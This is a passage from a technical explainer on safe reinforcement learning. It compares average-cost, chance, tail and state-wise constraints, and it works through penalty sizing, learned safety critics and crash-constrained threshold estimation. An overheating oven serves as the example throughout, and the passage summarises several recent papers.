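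| State-wise constraint | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The chance constraint doesn't account for how long a failure lasts, so it allows an oven that overheats for a whole hour in one bake out of forty. The tail constraint rules out that oven but allows one that overheats briefly in every bake. The tail constraint describes the danger better if the component fails from sustained heat, while the chance constraint is better if the component melts as soon as the temperature reaches 401 °F.

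The four rules differ only when the engineer tolerates some failure. Costs cannot be negative, so an average cost of zero requires a cost of zero in practically every episode. A failure probability of zero, or a limit of zero on the worst 5% of episodes, requires the same.

The meaning of the cost limit d also depends on how each step's cost is defined. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) defines it as the amount by which the step exceeds the safety limit. If the safety limit is 400 °F, 25 steps at 401 °F and a single step at 425 °F both add up to a cost of 25, so a cost limit of d = 25 treats them as equally bad.

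### When the best policy is a coin toss

Under a limit on average cost, the best policy may choose between actions at random. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example with a cost limit of 0.5, in which the best policy takes each of two actions half the time.

Suppose an oven controller can choose a fast bake, which earns a reward of 1 and causes one unsafe step with a cost of 1, or a slow bake, which earns no reward and is safe. If the policy picks the fast bake with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p. With a limit of 0.5 on expected cost, the best policy picks the fast bake with probability 0.5. On average, half of the bakes then have a cost of 1, which is twice the limit, and the other half have a cost of 0.

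A classic shield, which blocks actions that can lead to failure, would forbid the fast bake and leave the policy with no reward. A method that gives every episode its own budget of 0.5 would do the same, because a single fast bake exceeds that budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues present this as a weakness of both methods. It is a weakness for a cost like electricity, where only the total bill matters. If the unsafe step can burn a component, however, the shield is the better choice, and the engineer should not have written the requirement as an average.

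Their own algorithm, ProSh, gives the policy a risk budget to divide among its possible actions. With a budget of 0.5, the policy can assign a risk of 1 to the fast bake and 0 to the slow one, and choose each with probability 0.5. If a policy would exceed its budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, if the budget is 0.3 and the policy still gives each bake a probability of 0.5, the shield overrides its choice with a slow bake 40% of the time, which lowers the chance of a fast bake to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

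ProSh does not need a model of the environment, but it has to learn from data how low the future cost can be from each state. Its bound on the expected cost during training depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Turning a cost limit into a failure probability

An engineer may want a chance constraint but have an algorithm that accepts only cost limits. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if the costs are chosen suitably, any policy that meets the cost limits also satisfies the chance constraint.

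Number the steps of an episode from 0 to T, so that it has T + 1 states. Charge 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) for each safe one. If k states are unsafe, the total is

k (1 − δ/(T + 1)) − (T + 1 − k) δ/(T + 1) = k − δ.

For the oven with δ = 0.05, each unsafe step has a cost of 0.99995 and each safe step has a cost of −0.00005. The total cost is −0.05 for a bake with no unsafe steps and 2.95 for a bake with three.

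Now require the expected total to be at most zero, which means E[k] ≤ δ. Every failed episode has at least one unsafe state, so the probability of a failed episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe states:

P(k ≥ 1) ≤ E[k] ≤ δ.

The policy therefore meets the chance constraint.

The converse fails because a failed episode may contain many unsafe states. The oven that overheats throughout 2.5% of its bakes satisfies the chance constraint with δ = 0.05, but its expected number of unsafe states is 25, 500 times the cost limit. The two requirements would be equivalent only if every failed episode had exactly one unsafe state.

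The conversion is therefore stricter than the original requirement, and it becomes stricter the longer failures last. If each failure lasts 25 steps, the policy has to keep the share of failed episodes below 0.05/25, or 0.2%, although the requirement was meant to allow 5%. If the controller acts twice as often, the same failure spans twice as many steps and the allowed share halves to 0.1%, even though the oven and its components are the same.

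### What discounting does to the guarantee

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually *discount* the future by multiplying the reward or cost at step t by γ^t, for some γ slightly below 1. Discounting makes learning easier, but it also gives little weight to failures that happen late.

The robot experiments in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. The humanoid robot chose 50 actions per second in ten-second episodes, so each episode had 500 steps. An unsafe state at the first step counts in full, but one at the last step counts as 0.99^499, or about 0.0066. The credits for safe behaviour add up to about 0.0199 over the episode. A policy that reached an unsafe state at the last step of every episode would therefore have a total cost of about −0.013 and satisfy the cost limit.

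The paper's theorem accounts for this. With discounting, the cost limit guarantees a failure probability of at most κδ instead of δ, where

κ = (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^T) / (T + 1).

For an episode of eleven steps, κ is about 1.05, so a δ of 10% gives a failure probability bound of 10.5%. For the humanoid's 500 steps, κ is about 30 and the bound is 3. For a drone trained in the same study, with 1,000 steps per episode and δ = 0.05, κ is about 2,300 and the bound is about 115. The last two bounds guarantee nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1.

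An engineer can restore the guarantee by dividing the allowance δ/(T + 1) by κ. This makes the constraint far more conservative, because it has to protect against the failure that adds least to the discounted cost, which is one at the final step. For the humanoid, the probability of failure at the first step would then have to be below 0.07%. Setting γ to 1 also restores the guarantee, but the researchers found that γ below 1 worked better in practice.

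### Robots trained with a converted cost

The training algorithm in these experiments, RSGF-RL (robust safe gradient flow), works like a safety filter for changes to the policy. In each round, the standard learning algorithm PPO proposes a change, and RSGF-RL estimates the expected cost and how the change would affect it. If the change meets RSGF-RL's condition according to these estimates, RSGF-RL applies it. Otherwise, it applies the closest change that does.

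The researchers first tried to train on the chance constraint itself, but learning tended to stall, probably because the constraint gives a single yes or no for a whole episode, which reveals little about which of 500 actions to change. They therefore used the converted cost, but modified it so that a safe state receives full credit only if it is far from the failure set. The credit shrinks to zero at the set's boundary, which gives the policy a small incentive to stay away from it.

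A Unitree G1 humanoid was trained to walk, squat and crawl, with a separate failure set for each task. While walking, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, stay within tilt limits, and keep its centre of pressure between its feet. While squatting, it had to keep its base above 0.4 metres. While crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres.

In simulation, the walking policy broke its limits much less often than one trained with PPO alone, and it eventually reached a similar reward. In the squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than two established methods for cost limits and performed at least as well as either. PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well as RSGF-RL, but only when the penalty was well chosen.

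A small Crazyflie drone learned to fly to changing targets while some obstacles moved toward it. For the drone, "unsafe" meant coming within 0.1 metres of an obstacle or the edge of the arena, so the δ of 0.05 applied to near misses as well as collisions. Both robots then ran their policies in the real world without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles. These hardware tests were demonstrations and produced no measured failure rate to compare with δ.

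The theory also implies that if the first policy is safe, every later policy during training keeps its expected cost within a small margin of the limit, with a probability that falls as the number of updates grows. The margin depends on how many episodes the algorithm runs before each update and on systematic errors in its estimates.

The paper lists where its experiments depart from this theory. They used fewer episodes per update than the theorem requires and larger steps than it allows. Standard shortcuts in the code bias the estimates by amounts that nobody can bound tightly. In the crawling task, the height limit also changed from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, which the theory does not cover.

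According to the paper's formula, estimating the humanoid's expected cost to within 0.1, with 99% confidence over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run, would require at least 29 million episodes before each update. The whole run used the equivalent of 1.2 million episodes. Its good results are therefore evidence about these particular tasks, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

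### Is a positive limit a specification?

*SB-TRPO* argues that a positive cost limit is the wrong way to describe a dangerous failure. Any collision with a person is unacceptable, so a limit of 25 cannot have come from the safety requirement. In practice, researchers choose a limit that lets their algorithm learn. The paper estimates that this requires a limit of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, about 10 on a task where the robot pushes a box, and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. Because the required limit also varies with the algorithm and the size of the neural network, it is a tuning parameter, even if it appears in the formula as the definition of safety.

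The paper therefore sets the limit to zero and changes the algorithm to address a weakness of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a widely used method that switches to reducing cost alone whenever the policy breaks its limit. For example, a robot that enters a workshop sometimes picks up the right tool and sometimes knocks over a lamp. While the robot is still clumsy, the quickest way to reduce the cost is to stay out of the workshop, so under CPO it never learns to pick up the tool safely.

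SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve at least a set fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments. If the largest possible reduction would lower the expected cost from 20 to 12, SB-TRPO selects the update with the most reward among those that lower it to 14 or less. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that an idealised version of this rule approaches zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost.

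The practical version of SB-TRPO did not reach zero cost on the four harder tasks, where its average cost was between 8 and 18. It completed 66 to 79% of episodes without a violation on those tasks, compared with 98 to 100% on the three easier ones. The experiments also measured a "safe reward", which counts the reward of any episode with a violation as zero.

These averages would all satisfy the usual limit of 25. On the task with the lowest safety, a car-like robot drove to a goal among hazards with an average cost of 18, but a third of its episodes contained a violation. The robot would pass a check based only on average cost, even though its unsafe episodes must have averaged about 53.

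The paper also gave four other methods a limit of 15 in place of zero. The table shows the result for CPO, as the share of safe episodes followed by the safe reward:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO, limit 0 | CPO, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in circles inside a boundary | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 54%, 8.3 |
| Push a box to a goal | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 61%, 0.24 |
| Reach a goal among hazards | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 69%, 0.29 |
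| Swim within a speed limit | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 0.1%, 0.0014 |

With the higher cost limit of 15, the swimming robot used its full allowance and broke its speed limit in almost every episode. This is the paper's best evidence that a positive cost limit permits failures the task does not require, since the robot trained with SB-TRPO swam well and stayed within the speed limit in 98% of episodes.

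The results in the other rows are less one-sided. At a limit of zero, CPO often stayed safe by not doing anything useful, and raising the limit to 15 turned its negative rewards positive. The paper describes the gains on the easier tasks as insubstantial, but in the circling task the safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO, a related method.

SB-TRPO also has a tuning parameter, the required share of the cost reduction. The experiments varied it between 60% and 90%, and higher values gave more safety and less reward. The engineer still has to choose this number, but it no longer appears in the definition of safety, so testers can hold the finished robot to zero violations regardless of how it was trained.

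### Where an average is the right limit

A cost limit is a good specification when the harm itself accumulates. *SB-TRPO* accepts this for resource use and wear, and gives the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out.

Suppose that a heating element wears out after 10,000 minutes above 380 °F, and its manufacturer promises 400 bakes. The average bake can therefore spend at most 25 minutes above 380 °F. The total after 400 bakes will be about the same whether every bake spends 25 minutes there or half of them spend 50 and the rest spend none. Because the limit comes from the lifetime of a part, it stays the same if the engineer switches to another algorithm.

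A limit on the average is a little less suitable for battery use. A robot that uses 80% of its charge on average may still run out on one mission in ten, and it cannot use the charge left over from the other nine. If an empty battery strands the robot, the engineer needs a chance constraint on each mission. A limit on the average is enough if the robot can recharge anywhere and the owner cares only about the electricity bill.

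A zero limit can also stop an algorithm from learning. Many algorithms enforce a cost limit with a *multiplier* λ, an automatic penalty that they subtract from the reward for each unit of cost. After each round of training they update it with

λ ← λ + η (average cost − d),

where η is a small positive number. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 35 raises the penalty and an average cost of 15 lowers it. With a limit of zero, the average cost is never below the limit, so the penalty can rise but never fall. If early accidents push it too high, it stays there and the policy may never dare to try anything useful.

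### Enforcing a limit in every state

A single multiplier also gives the penalty the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this usually makes a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. For the oven, a penalty strong enough to limit heating at 395 °F may also discourage heating at 200 °F.

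One formulation requires the policy to be safe from every starting state. For each state, the discounted costs of all future violations must sum to zero. Discounting does not weaken this requirement, because a late violation may count for very little but still makes the sum greater than zero.

Constraining each state separately requires a separate multiplier, or penalty weight, for every combination of temperature and heating rate. There are infinitely many combinations, so a neural network has to supply the multipliers. Such networks tend to make training oscillate. The penalty rises only after the policy has become unsafe, and by the time it is high enough, the policy may already have changed. Raising the penalty at 398 °F also raises it at nearby temperatures that are harmless. Once the policy stops visiting the dangerous states, further training can erase the penalties the network learned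 for them.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the oscillation by adding a second penalty, which grows with the square of the violation and takes effect immediately, and by training the network toward a target value calculated for each state. In their experiments, their method was safer and earned higher rewards than existing methods.

No policy can satisfy a state-wise constraint from a state outside the viability kernel. Li and colleagues therefore give their policy two goals. In states from which it can still satisfy the constraint, the policy maximises reward using only actions that keep it safe. In all other states, it ignores reward and tries to minimise the worst future violation.

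Li and colleagues also address the difficulty of representing two separate safe actions in one policy. Many algorithms represent a policy as an average action with some random variation around it. If a drone is flying straight at a pillar, it can safely pass on the left or the right, but the average of those two actions would fly it into the pillar. Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, because it can represent both routes at once. Their constraint is strict in theory, but the policy uses a function learned from data to determine which actions are safe, so they had to test its safety by experiment.

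### Limits on the worst episodes

An engineer who can tolerate small failures but not large ones needs to limit the tail of the cost distribution. One measure for this is the *value-at-risk*, which at the 95% level is the cost that 95% of episodes do not exceed. For the oven that overheats throughout 2.5% of its bakes, it is zero, because more than 95% of the bakes are perfect. The *conditional value-at-risk* at the same level is the average cost of the worst 5% of bakes, which is 500. At the 99% level, both measures are 1,000. The engineer therefore has to choose the level as carefully as the limit, because the value-at-risk at the 95% level can leave out a catastrophe that occurs in fewer than 5% of episodes.

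Both measures are hard to estimate during training. Among 100 episodes, the worst 1% is a single episode, so one unusual run can change the estimate substantially. Collecting more episodes takes time, and each update changes the policy, so old episodes come from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

In *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the engineer specifies an acceptable distribution of episode costs, for example one in which most episodes have zero cost, very few reach the limit, and the rest mostly have low costs. SteinGate measures how far recent episodes deviate from this distribution and calculates an upper bound on the risk, without estimating the tail of the cost distribution directly. Training aims to increase reward while the bound is acceptable, and otherwise aims only to reduce cost.

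SteinGate divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. With a limit of 25, an episode that costs 30 and one that costs 1,000 both count as 1. The cap simplifies the mathematics and suits problems where all violations are equally bad. However, it means the bound controls how often episodes exceed the limit, but not by how much. In simulated control tasks, SteinGate reduced both the number and the size of violations during training.

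### What the probability is counted over

A failure probability may apply to one decision, one episode, one training run or the whole life of a product.

In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) define the failure probability per decision. In their main example, an algorithm chooses a drug dose for one patient after another. Many earlier algorithms limit each patient's expected side effects, but Dragazis and Pacchiano require the side effects that the patient actually experiences to stay below a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that a larger dose makes side effects worse on average and less predictable.

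Suppose that a full dose causes an average side effect of 1, with random variation on a scale of 0.3, and that the threshold is also 1. A limit on the expected side effect allows the full dose, and about half the patients then exceed the threshold. The stricter requirement allows only the fraction f of the full effect that satisfies

f (1 + 0.3 √(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ 1.

The largest allowed value of f is 0.58 for δ = 0.05 and 0.47 for δ = 0.001. Making the risk fifty times smaller reduces the treatment's effect by less than a fifth because the formula assumes that extreme reactions become rare very quickly. If they don't, the calculated dose is too high.

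Dragazis and Pacchiano use a second probability, δ′, for the chance that the algorithm has misjudged how patients respond. With δ = 0.001, each new patient faces a separate small risk of an unusual reaction, but a misjudgment can affect many patients at once because the algorithm uses the same wrong estimate to calculate all their doses.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within d in every training episode. The algorithm draws many possible models of the system from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within d in all of them. The guarantee holds because, with enough models, at least one is probably close to the real system.

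The probability therefore applies to the average cost, and individual bakes can still fail. The guarantee also requires a starting policy that is safe in every plausible model and a known bound on the norm of the unknown part of the system. Engineers cannot supply this kind of bound in safe Bayesian optimization.

A chance constraint also averages over starting conditions. Suppose that 4% of bakes start with the oven still hot from the previous bake, and that the controller overheats the oven in all of these bakes and no others. The controller satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, but in a bakery that bakes one loaf after another, nearly every bake would start with a hot oven and overheat it. To prevent this, the engineer can require the failure probability to be at most δ for each starting condition separately.

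Finally, small risks accumulate over episodes just as they do over the minutes of one bake. If each episode has an independent failure probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk per episode | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

An oven that bakes three times a day completes 1,000 bakes in eleven months. If the risk of overheating is 0.001 per bake, the oven is more likely than not to overheat within its first year. To keep the chance of overheating even once in 1,000 bakes at 1%, the engineer has to reduce the risk per bake to about 1 in 100,000.

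The calculation changes if failures are not independent. Suppose 1,000 ovens run the same software, and a voltage pattern that occurs in the mains on one day in a thousand makes them all overheat. Each oven has a daily failure risk of 0.001, and the manufacturer can expect an average of one failure per day, as with independent ovens. But the chance that at least one oven fails on a given day is 0.1% instead of 63%, and when one fails, all 1,000 do. A limit on each oven's risk does not distinguish these two cases, so a manufacturer worried about simultaneous failures needs a separate limit on how many ovens may fail together.

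## How large a penalty for failure must be

Many engineers use a fixed penalty p instead of adjusting a multiplier during training. They subtract p from the reward when the system fails and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Bista objected that a policy can lose 100 points in a collision and still gain more than that elsewhere. A larger penalty might prevent this. If some finite penalty rules out failure completely, it works as a constraint. Otherwise, the penalty is only a heuristic that discourages failure.

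### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose a controller chooses once between two options. The safe one earns 1 point at every step forever. The risky one earns 6 points at step 0 and 6 at step 1, then fails at step 2 and earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the options are worth

safe: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

risky: 6 + 0.9 × 6 − 0.81p = 11.4 − 0.81p.

Without a penalty, the risky option is better. The safe option becomes better once the penalty p exceeds 1.4/0.81, or about 1.73. Raising p further makes no difference, because the best policy never incurs the penalty. It earns exactly 10 whether p is 2 or 2,000,000.

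The minimum penalty depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Safe option | Risky option before the penalty | Weight of the penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 11.94 | 0.98 | No penalty needed |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.4 | 0.81 | 1.73 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 10.2 | 0.49 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 0.25 | 28 |

A low γ shortens the horizon, which favours the risky option in two ways. Discounting removes most of the safe option's value, because most of its reward comes late. The penalty also shrinks more than the risky option's rewards, because it comes after them.

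The penalty must be larger when failure takes longer to occur. If the risky option earns 6 points per step for ten steps and fails at step 10, the penalty must exceed 83 for γ = 0.9 and 10,228 for γ = 0.5.

### When a penalty works as a constraint

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, for a broad class of systems, every penalty above some finite number p* produces a safe value function. A *value function* gives the highest total discounted reward that a controller can obtain from each state. They call it safe if every controller that achieves these values avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel and also obtains as much reward as any failure-free controller can.

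The proof compares states inside and outside the viability kernel. From a state inside, some controller can avoid failure forever and never incur the penalty p, so the state's value is at least the return of the best safe controller, whatever p is. From a state outside, the system fails within some number of steps T_f whatever the controller does, so the penalty lowers the value by at least γ^T_f × p. Raising p therefore lowers the values outside the kernel without limit, while those inside stay above a fixed level. When p is large enough, no reward for leaving the kernel can make up for the difference. Every optimal controller then stays inside, where it never incurs the penalty, so the penalty doesn't distort the task.

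For systems that move in discrete steps, the paper gives the formula

p* = [R_out (1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T_f.

R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, R_leave is the highest reward for a step that ends outside it, and R_stay is the lowest reward for a step that stays inside. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe controller. In the example with γ = 0.9, the first lost state is one step from failure, so T_f = 1 and the formula gives 7.73. This is 6 more than necessary, because the formula allows for another reward of 6 at the moment of failure.

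The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, so the same input in the same state always has the same result.
- Rewards are bounded and discounted, so no reward is large enough to outweigh every penalty.
- The system starts inside the viability kernel.
- Failure ends the run. If the run continues, the result still holds with a larger penalty, which has to offset whatever the controller can earn after failing.
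- An optimal controller exists for the penalized problem.
- A single T_f limits the time to failure from every lost state.

The oven with stored heat violates the last assumption. At 390 °F with a heating rate of 8, its margin b is −6, and it passes 400 °F after two minutes with the heater off. With the same heating rate and b = −0.01, it takes eleven minutes. The time to failure grows as b approaches zero from below, so no single T_f covers every lost state.

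Massiani and colleagues regard this as a flaw of smooth models more than of real machines. Their example is honeybees, whose measured landing paths imply that touchdown takes infinitely long. Bees land in finite time because they extend their legs and touch the surface early. An engineer can restore the assumption by rounding the oven's state to a finite grid. The engineer can instead apply the penalty as soon as b falls below zero, which makes T_f zero but requires a model good enough to calculate b.

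### Rewards that raise the minimum

Massiani and colleagues also calculated the minimum penalty for a simulated satellite with γ = 0.6. The satellite had to reach a target height and stay there, and it failed if it crashed or drifted out of radio range. They kept the failure set the same and changed only the reward:

| Reward | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target height with zero speed, otherwise 0 | Any positive number |
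| 1 anywhere near the target height, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, and a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

The second reward also gives positive reward to a satellite that is passing the target too fast to be saved. In some savable states, the third takes away so much reward for surviving that failing early can lose less. Engineers often add such rewards to speed up learning, but here the added rewards raised the minimum penalty from almost nothing to more than 100. Multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the minimum penalty by ten. We therefore can't judge whether a penalty of 100 is large enough for safety without knowing the rewards, the discount factor and the time to failure.

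A longer horizon does not always lower the minimum penalty. In another example from the paper, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second until it hits the ground. Suppose the crossing takes five seconds and the fall takes one. With a horizon of a quarter of a second, the penalty must exceed 27. At 1.5 seconds it must exceed only 4.2, but at 100 seconds the minimum rises to 5.9, because the robot then takes into account all the points it loses while crossing.

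How large a penalty must be also depends on its shape. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties such as squares typically enforce a limit exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. Suppose an oven's score rises by 1 point for each degree above its limit and falls by p times the square of the excess. The score is highest at an excess of 1/(2p) degrees, which is 0.005 for p = 100 and stays above zero for any finite p. If the penalty is instead p times the excess itself, the score is highest at zero excess for any p above 1.

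### Why engineers cannot simply choose a huge penalty

Calculating p* requires the viability kernel and the longest time to failure, which engineers usually don't know. Choosing an enormous penalty avoids the calculation, but the theorem describes exact value functions, and in practice a neural network has to learn them from data. A network that must output −1,000,000 for one state and distinguish 9 from 10 in a neighbouring one is hard to train. Changing its output for lost states also changes its output for savable ones, so the separation in the proof no longer holds. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough for such approximations.

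A large penalty can also stop exploration. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a car still learning to drive may never move if the collision penalty is large, because it drives so badly that staying still scores better. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the car improves.

Finding a suitable penalty by trial and error takes time. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning, describes a search that needed seven complete training runs to find one coefficient.

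The theorem also applies only to the optimal controller, once learning is finished. Without a model or earlier data, a learning algorithm discovers the penalty by failing. Kushwaha and Biron warn that violations can occur even with penalties, particularly early in exploration.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, move many of these failures into a learned model of the system. Their algorithm simulates short sequences of actions, ten steps long in the experiments, and penalizes those that end in failure. They charge a penalty C at every step after a failure and prove that, in a deterministic system, it is large enough if

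C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and H is the largest number of steps from an unsafe action to the failure it causes. In the example above, the risky choice at step 0 leads to failure at step 2, so H = 2. With γ = 0.9, C must exceed 0.173. A penalty of 0.173 at every step forever has the same discounted total as a single penalty of 1.73.

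The algorithm recalculates C from the rewards it has observed, so nobody has to tune it. On four simulated robots, it matched or outperformed earlier model-free safe learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. Some violations remained because the learned model was imperfect and had to be trained on real failures. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

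### When some risk remains

In a random system, a larger penalty can change the best policy even after it has become very safe. Suppose an oven can run a fast bake, which earns 2 points and burns a component with probability 1%, or a slow bake, which earns 1 point and burns one with probability 0.1%. It can also stay off. The best choice depends on the penalty for a burnt component:

| Penalty | Best choice | Risk per bake |
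|---|---|---|
| Below 111 | Fast bake | 1% |
| 111 to 1,000 | Slow bake | 0.1% |
| Above 1,000 | Stay off | 0 |

The penalty now determines how much performance the controller gives up to avoid failure. If an engineer sets it too high for an oven, the oven will never bake. For a drone in strong gusts, zero risk may be unattainable, because every way of flying has some chance of a crash. Massiani and colleagues recommend setting a limit on the risk for such systems, and they expect penalties to reduce performance.

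A fixed penalty cannot reliably enforce such a limit either. In the earlier example with a cost limit of 0.5, the best policy chose the fast bake half the time. Each fast bake earned 1 point and caused one unsafe step. With a penalty below 1 per unsafe step, the best policy always chooses the fast bake, and with a penalty above 1 it never does. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, however often they choose the fast bake, so the algorithm may return one that breaks the limit.

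Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define a safe policy for random systems as one with the lowest achievable probability of failure. They study tasks without discounting that end at a goal or a failure, and derive a sufficient penalty of

(R_max − R_min) × D/C.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and D is the longest expected time until the task ends. C measures how much the controller's choices affect the probability of failure. It is 1 in a deterministic system and approaches 0 as the system becomes more random. If R_max and R_min differ by 1 and D is 100 steps, the penalty is 100 for C = 1 and 1,000 for C = 0.1.

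Since D and C are hard to measure, their algorithm estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. In a simulated navigation task, it failed much less often than two methods with a cost limit of zero, but it also earned less reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leads to very cautious policies. For the oven above, it would require the heater to stay off.

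Some algorithms, such as the popular soft actor-critic, deliberately add randomness by rewarding a policy for varying its actions. A weight α sets the size of this reward. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe, because the policy gives every action some probability. If it chooses between a safe action and an unsafe one worth 5 points less, it picks the unsafe one 0.7% of the time when α = 1 and 12% of the time when α = 2.5, so the penalty has to grow with α. However, once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, the most likely action in each savable state is safe. An engineer can therefore train the random policy and then always use its most likely action.

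The same paper found that this randomness has a benefit, because a policy trained to keep many options open avoids states in which only a few actions are safe. Simulated pendulums and hopping robots trained with a higher α withstood stronger disturbances, but the robots hopped more slowly, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

### Learned critics as safety constraints

A *critic* is a reinforcement learning algorithm's estimate of future reward. An engineer can train a separate critic for safety and use it to filter actions, instead of combining safety and performance in one critic. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trained such a critic to estimate the probability of future failure, but its safety proof assumes the critic is already optimal.

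*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) trains the critic with a reward of 1 for each safe step and ends the run at failure. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the system can stay safe forever is worth 100, while a state that leads to failure within ten steps is worth at most 9.6. Any threshold between these values separates the two groups, and subtracting it from the critic's value gives a control barrier function. If the threshold is midway between them, the critic can be wrong by almost 45 and still classify every state correctly.

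The experiments used a threshold of 50, which rests on the unstated assumption that doomed systems fail within 68 steps, since a state 69 steps from failure is worth slightly more than 50. Like the minimum penalty, the threshold on the critic therefore depends on the discount factor and the time to failure.

A policy could perform well even when its critic was poor. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, a policy trained with an ordinary critic scored 493 out of 500, but the critic met the conditions for a barrier function in only 48% of the sampled states. Limiting the critic's output to the possible range and training it directly on failed states improved the result. Even the best critic did not prevent every failure when it filtered random actions.

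Later work tries to account for the critic's errors. Li and colleagues show that if the error is at most ε, requiring a margin of ε instead of zero excludes unsafe actions that look safe. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) compares each prediction with a value calculated after the next observation and uses the errors to decide when to switch to a backup policy. *FAITH* (2026) trains the task policy on reward alone and leaves safety to a learned filter. It describes the filter's safety condition as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, because discounting and approximation errors affect it.

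A critic trained from scratch also needs many examples of failure. Tan and colleagues therefore trained critics for three simulated walking robots on existing recordings, which required no new failures. Recordings of random behaviour gave the best filter for two of the three robots, ahead of recordings of expert walking. The tests also used random actions, so a filter for a skilled walking policy might need different data.

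## Learning a threshold that nobody can state

The methods described so far need the engineer to supply a number, even if it is only a judgement such as 0.5 radians per second. Sometimes nobody can. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen or a passenger is uncomfortable, but the motor current that causes the fall or the acceleration that causes the discomfort may be unknown.

A failed trial often produces no measurement. Stenger and colleagues describe an unstable controller that forces the experimenter to stop the trial early. Operators and automatic safety functions also abort trials that look dangerous. Researchers call this a *crash constraint*. A successful trial returns a score, but a failed one shows only that it failed.

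Suppose the oven contains an unmarked thermal fuse. When the fuse blows, it cuts power to the heater and the temperature recorder, and the recording is lost. A common workaround is to give every failed bake a fixed bad score. But a Gaussian process models scores as changing smoothly, so a very bad score also lowers its predictions for good settings nearby, while a mildly bad score does little to keep the algorithm from failing again. According to Stenger and colleagues, choosing a penalty that avoids both problems may take substantial expert knowledge.

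### Estimating the threshold from crashes

*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) leaves the score of a failed trial undefined and records the failure in a model of the constraint. The model, GPCR (Gaussian process for classified regression), combines measurements from successful trials with labels from failed ones.

Let q be the quantity that causes the failure, here the oven's peak temperature, and let c be the unknown threshold, so that the safety function is g = c − q. A successful bake returns a noisy measurement y of q. The model treats the two outcomes differently:

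- After a success, q must be at or below c, and it is probably close to y.
- After a failure, q must be at or above c, and all such values fit the label equally well.

In symbols, with l = 1 for a success and l = 0 for a failure, the likelihood is

p(y, l | q) = [H(c − q) · N(y; q, σ²)]^l · [H(q − c)]^(1 − l).

H is 1 if its argument is zero or positive and 0 otherwise. N(y; q, σ²) is the bell curve for a measurement y of a true value q, with noise of standard deviation σ.

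The model treats c as one of its parameters. The estimate of c is the value that best fits both the full set of results and a *prior*, a distribution specifying in advance which values are plausible. The prior allows only thresholds above the highest measurement from a successful trial.

Suppose that bakes at heater powers of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 peak at 328, 371 and 392 °F, and that a bake at 0.8 blows the fuse. From the three successes, the Gaussian process predicts that the failed bake would have reached 414 °F, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The failure is more probable under some thresholds than others:

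| Possible threshold | Probability that the bake at 0.8 exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 393 °F | 98% |
| 400 °F | 92% |
| 410 °F | 66% |
| 430 °F | 5% |

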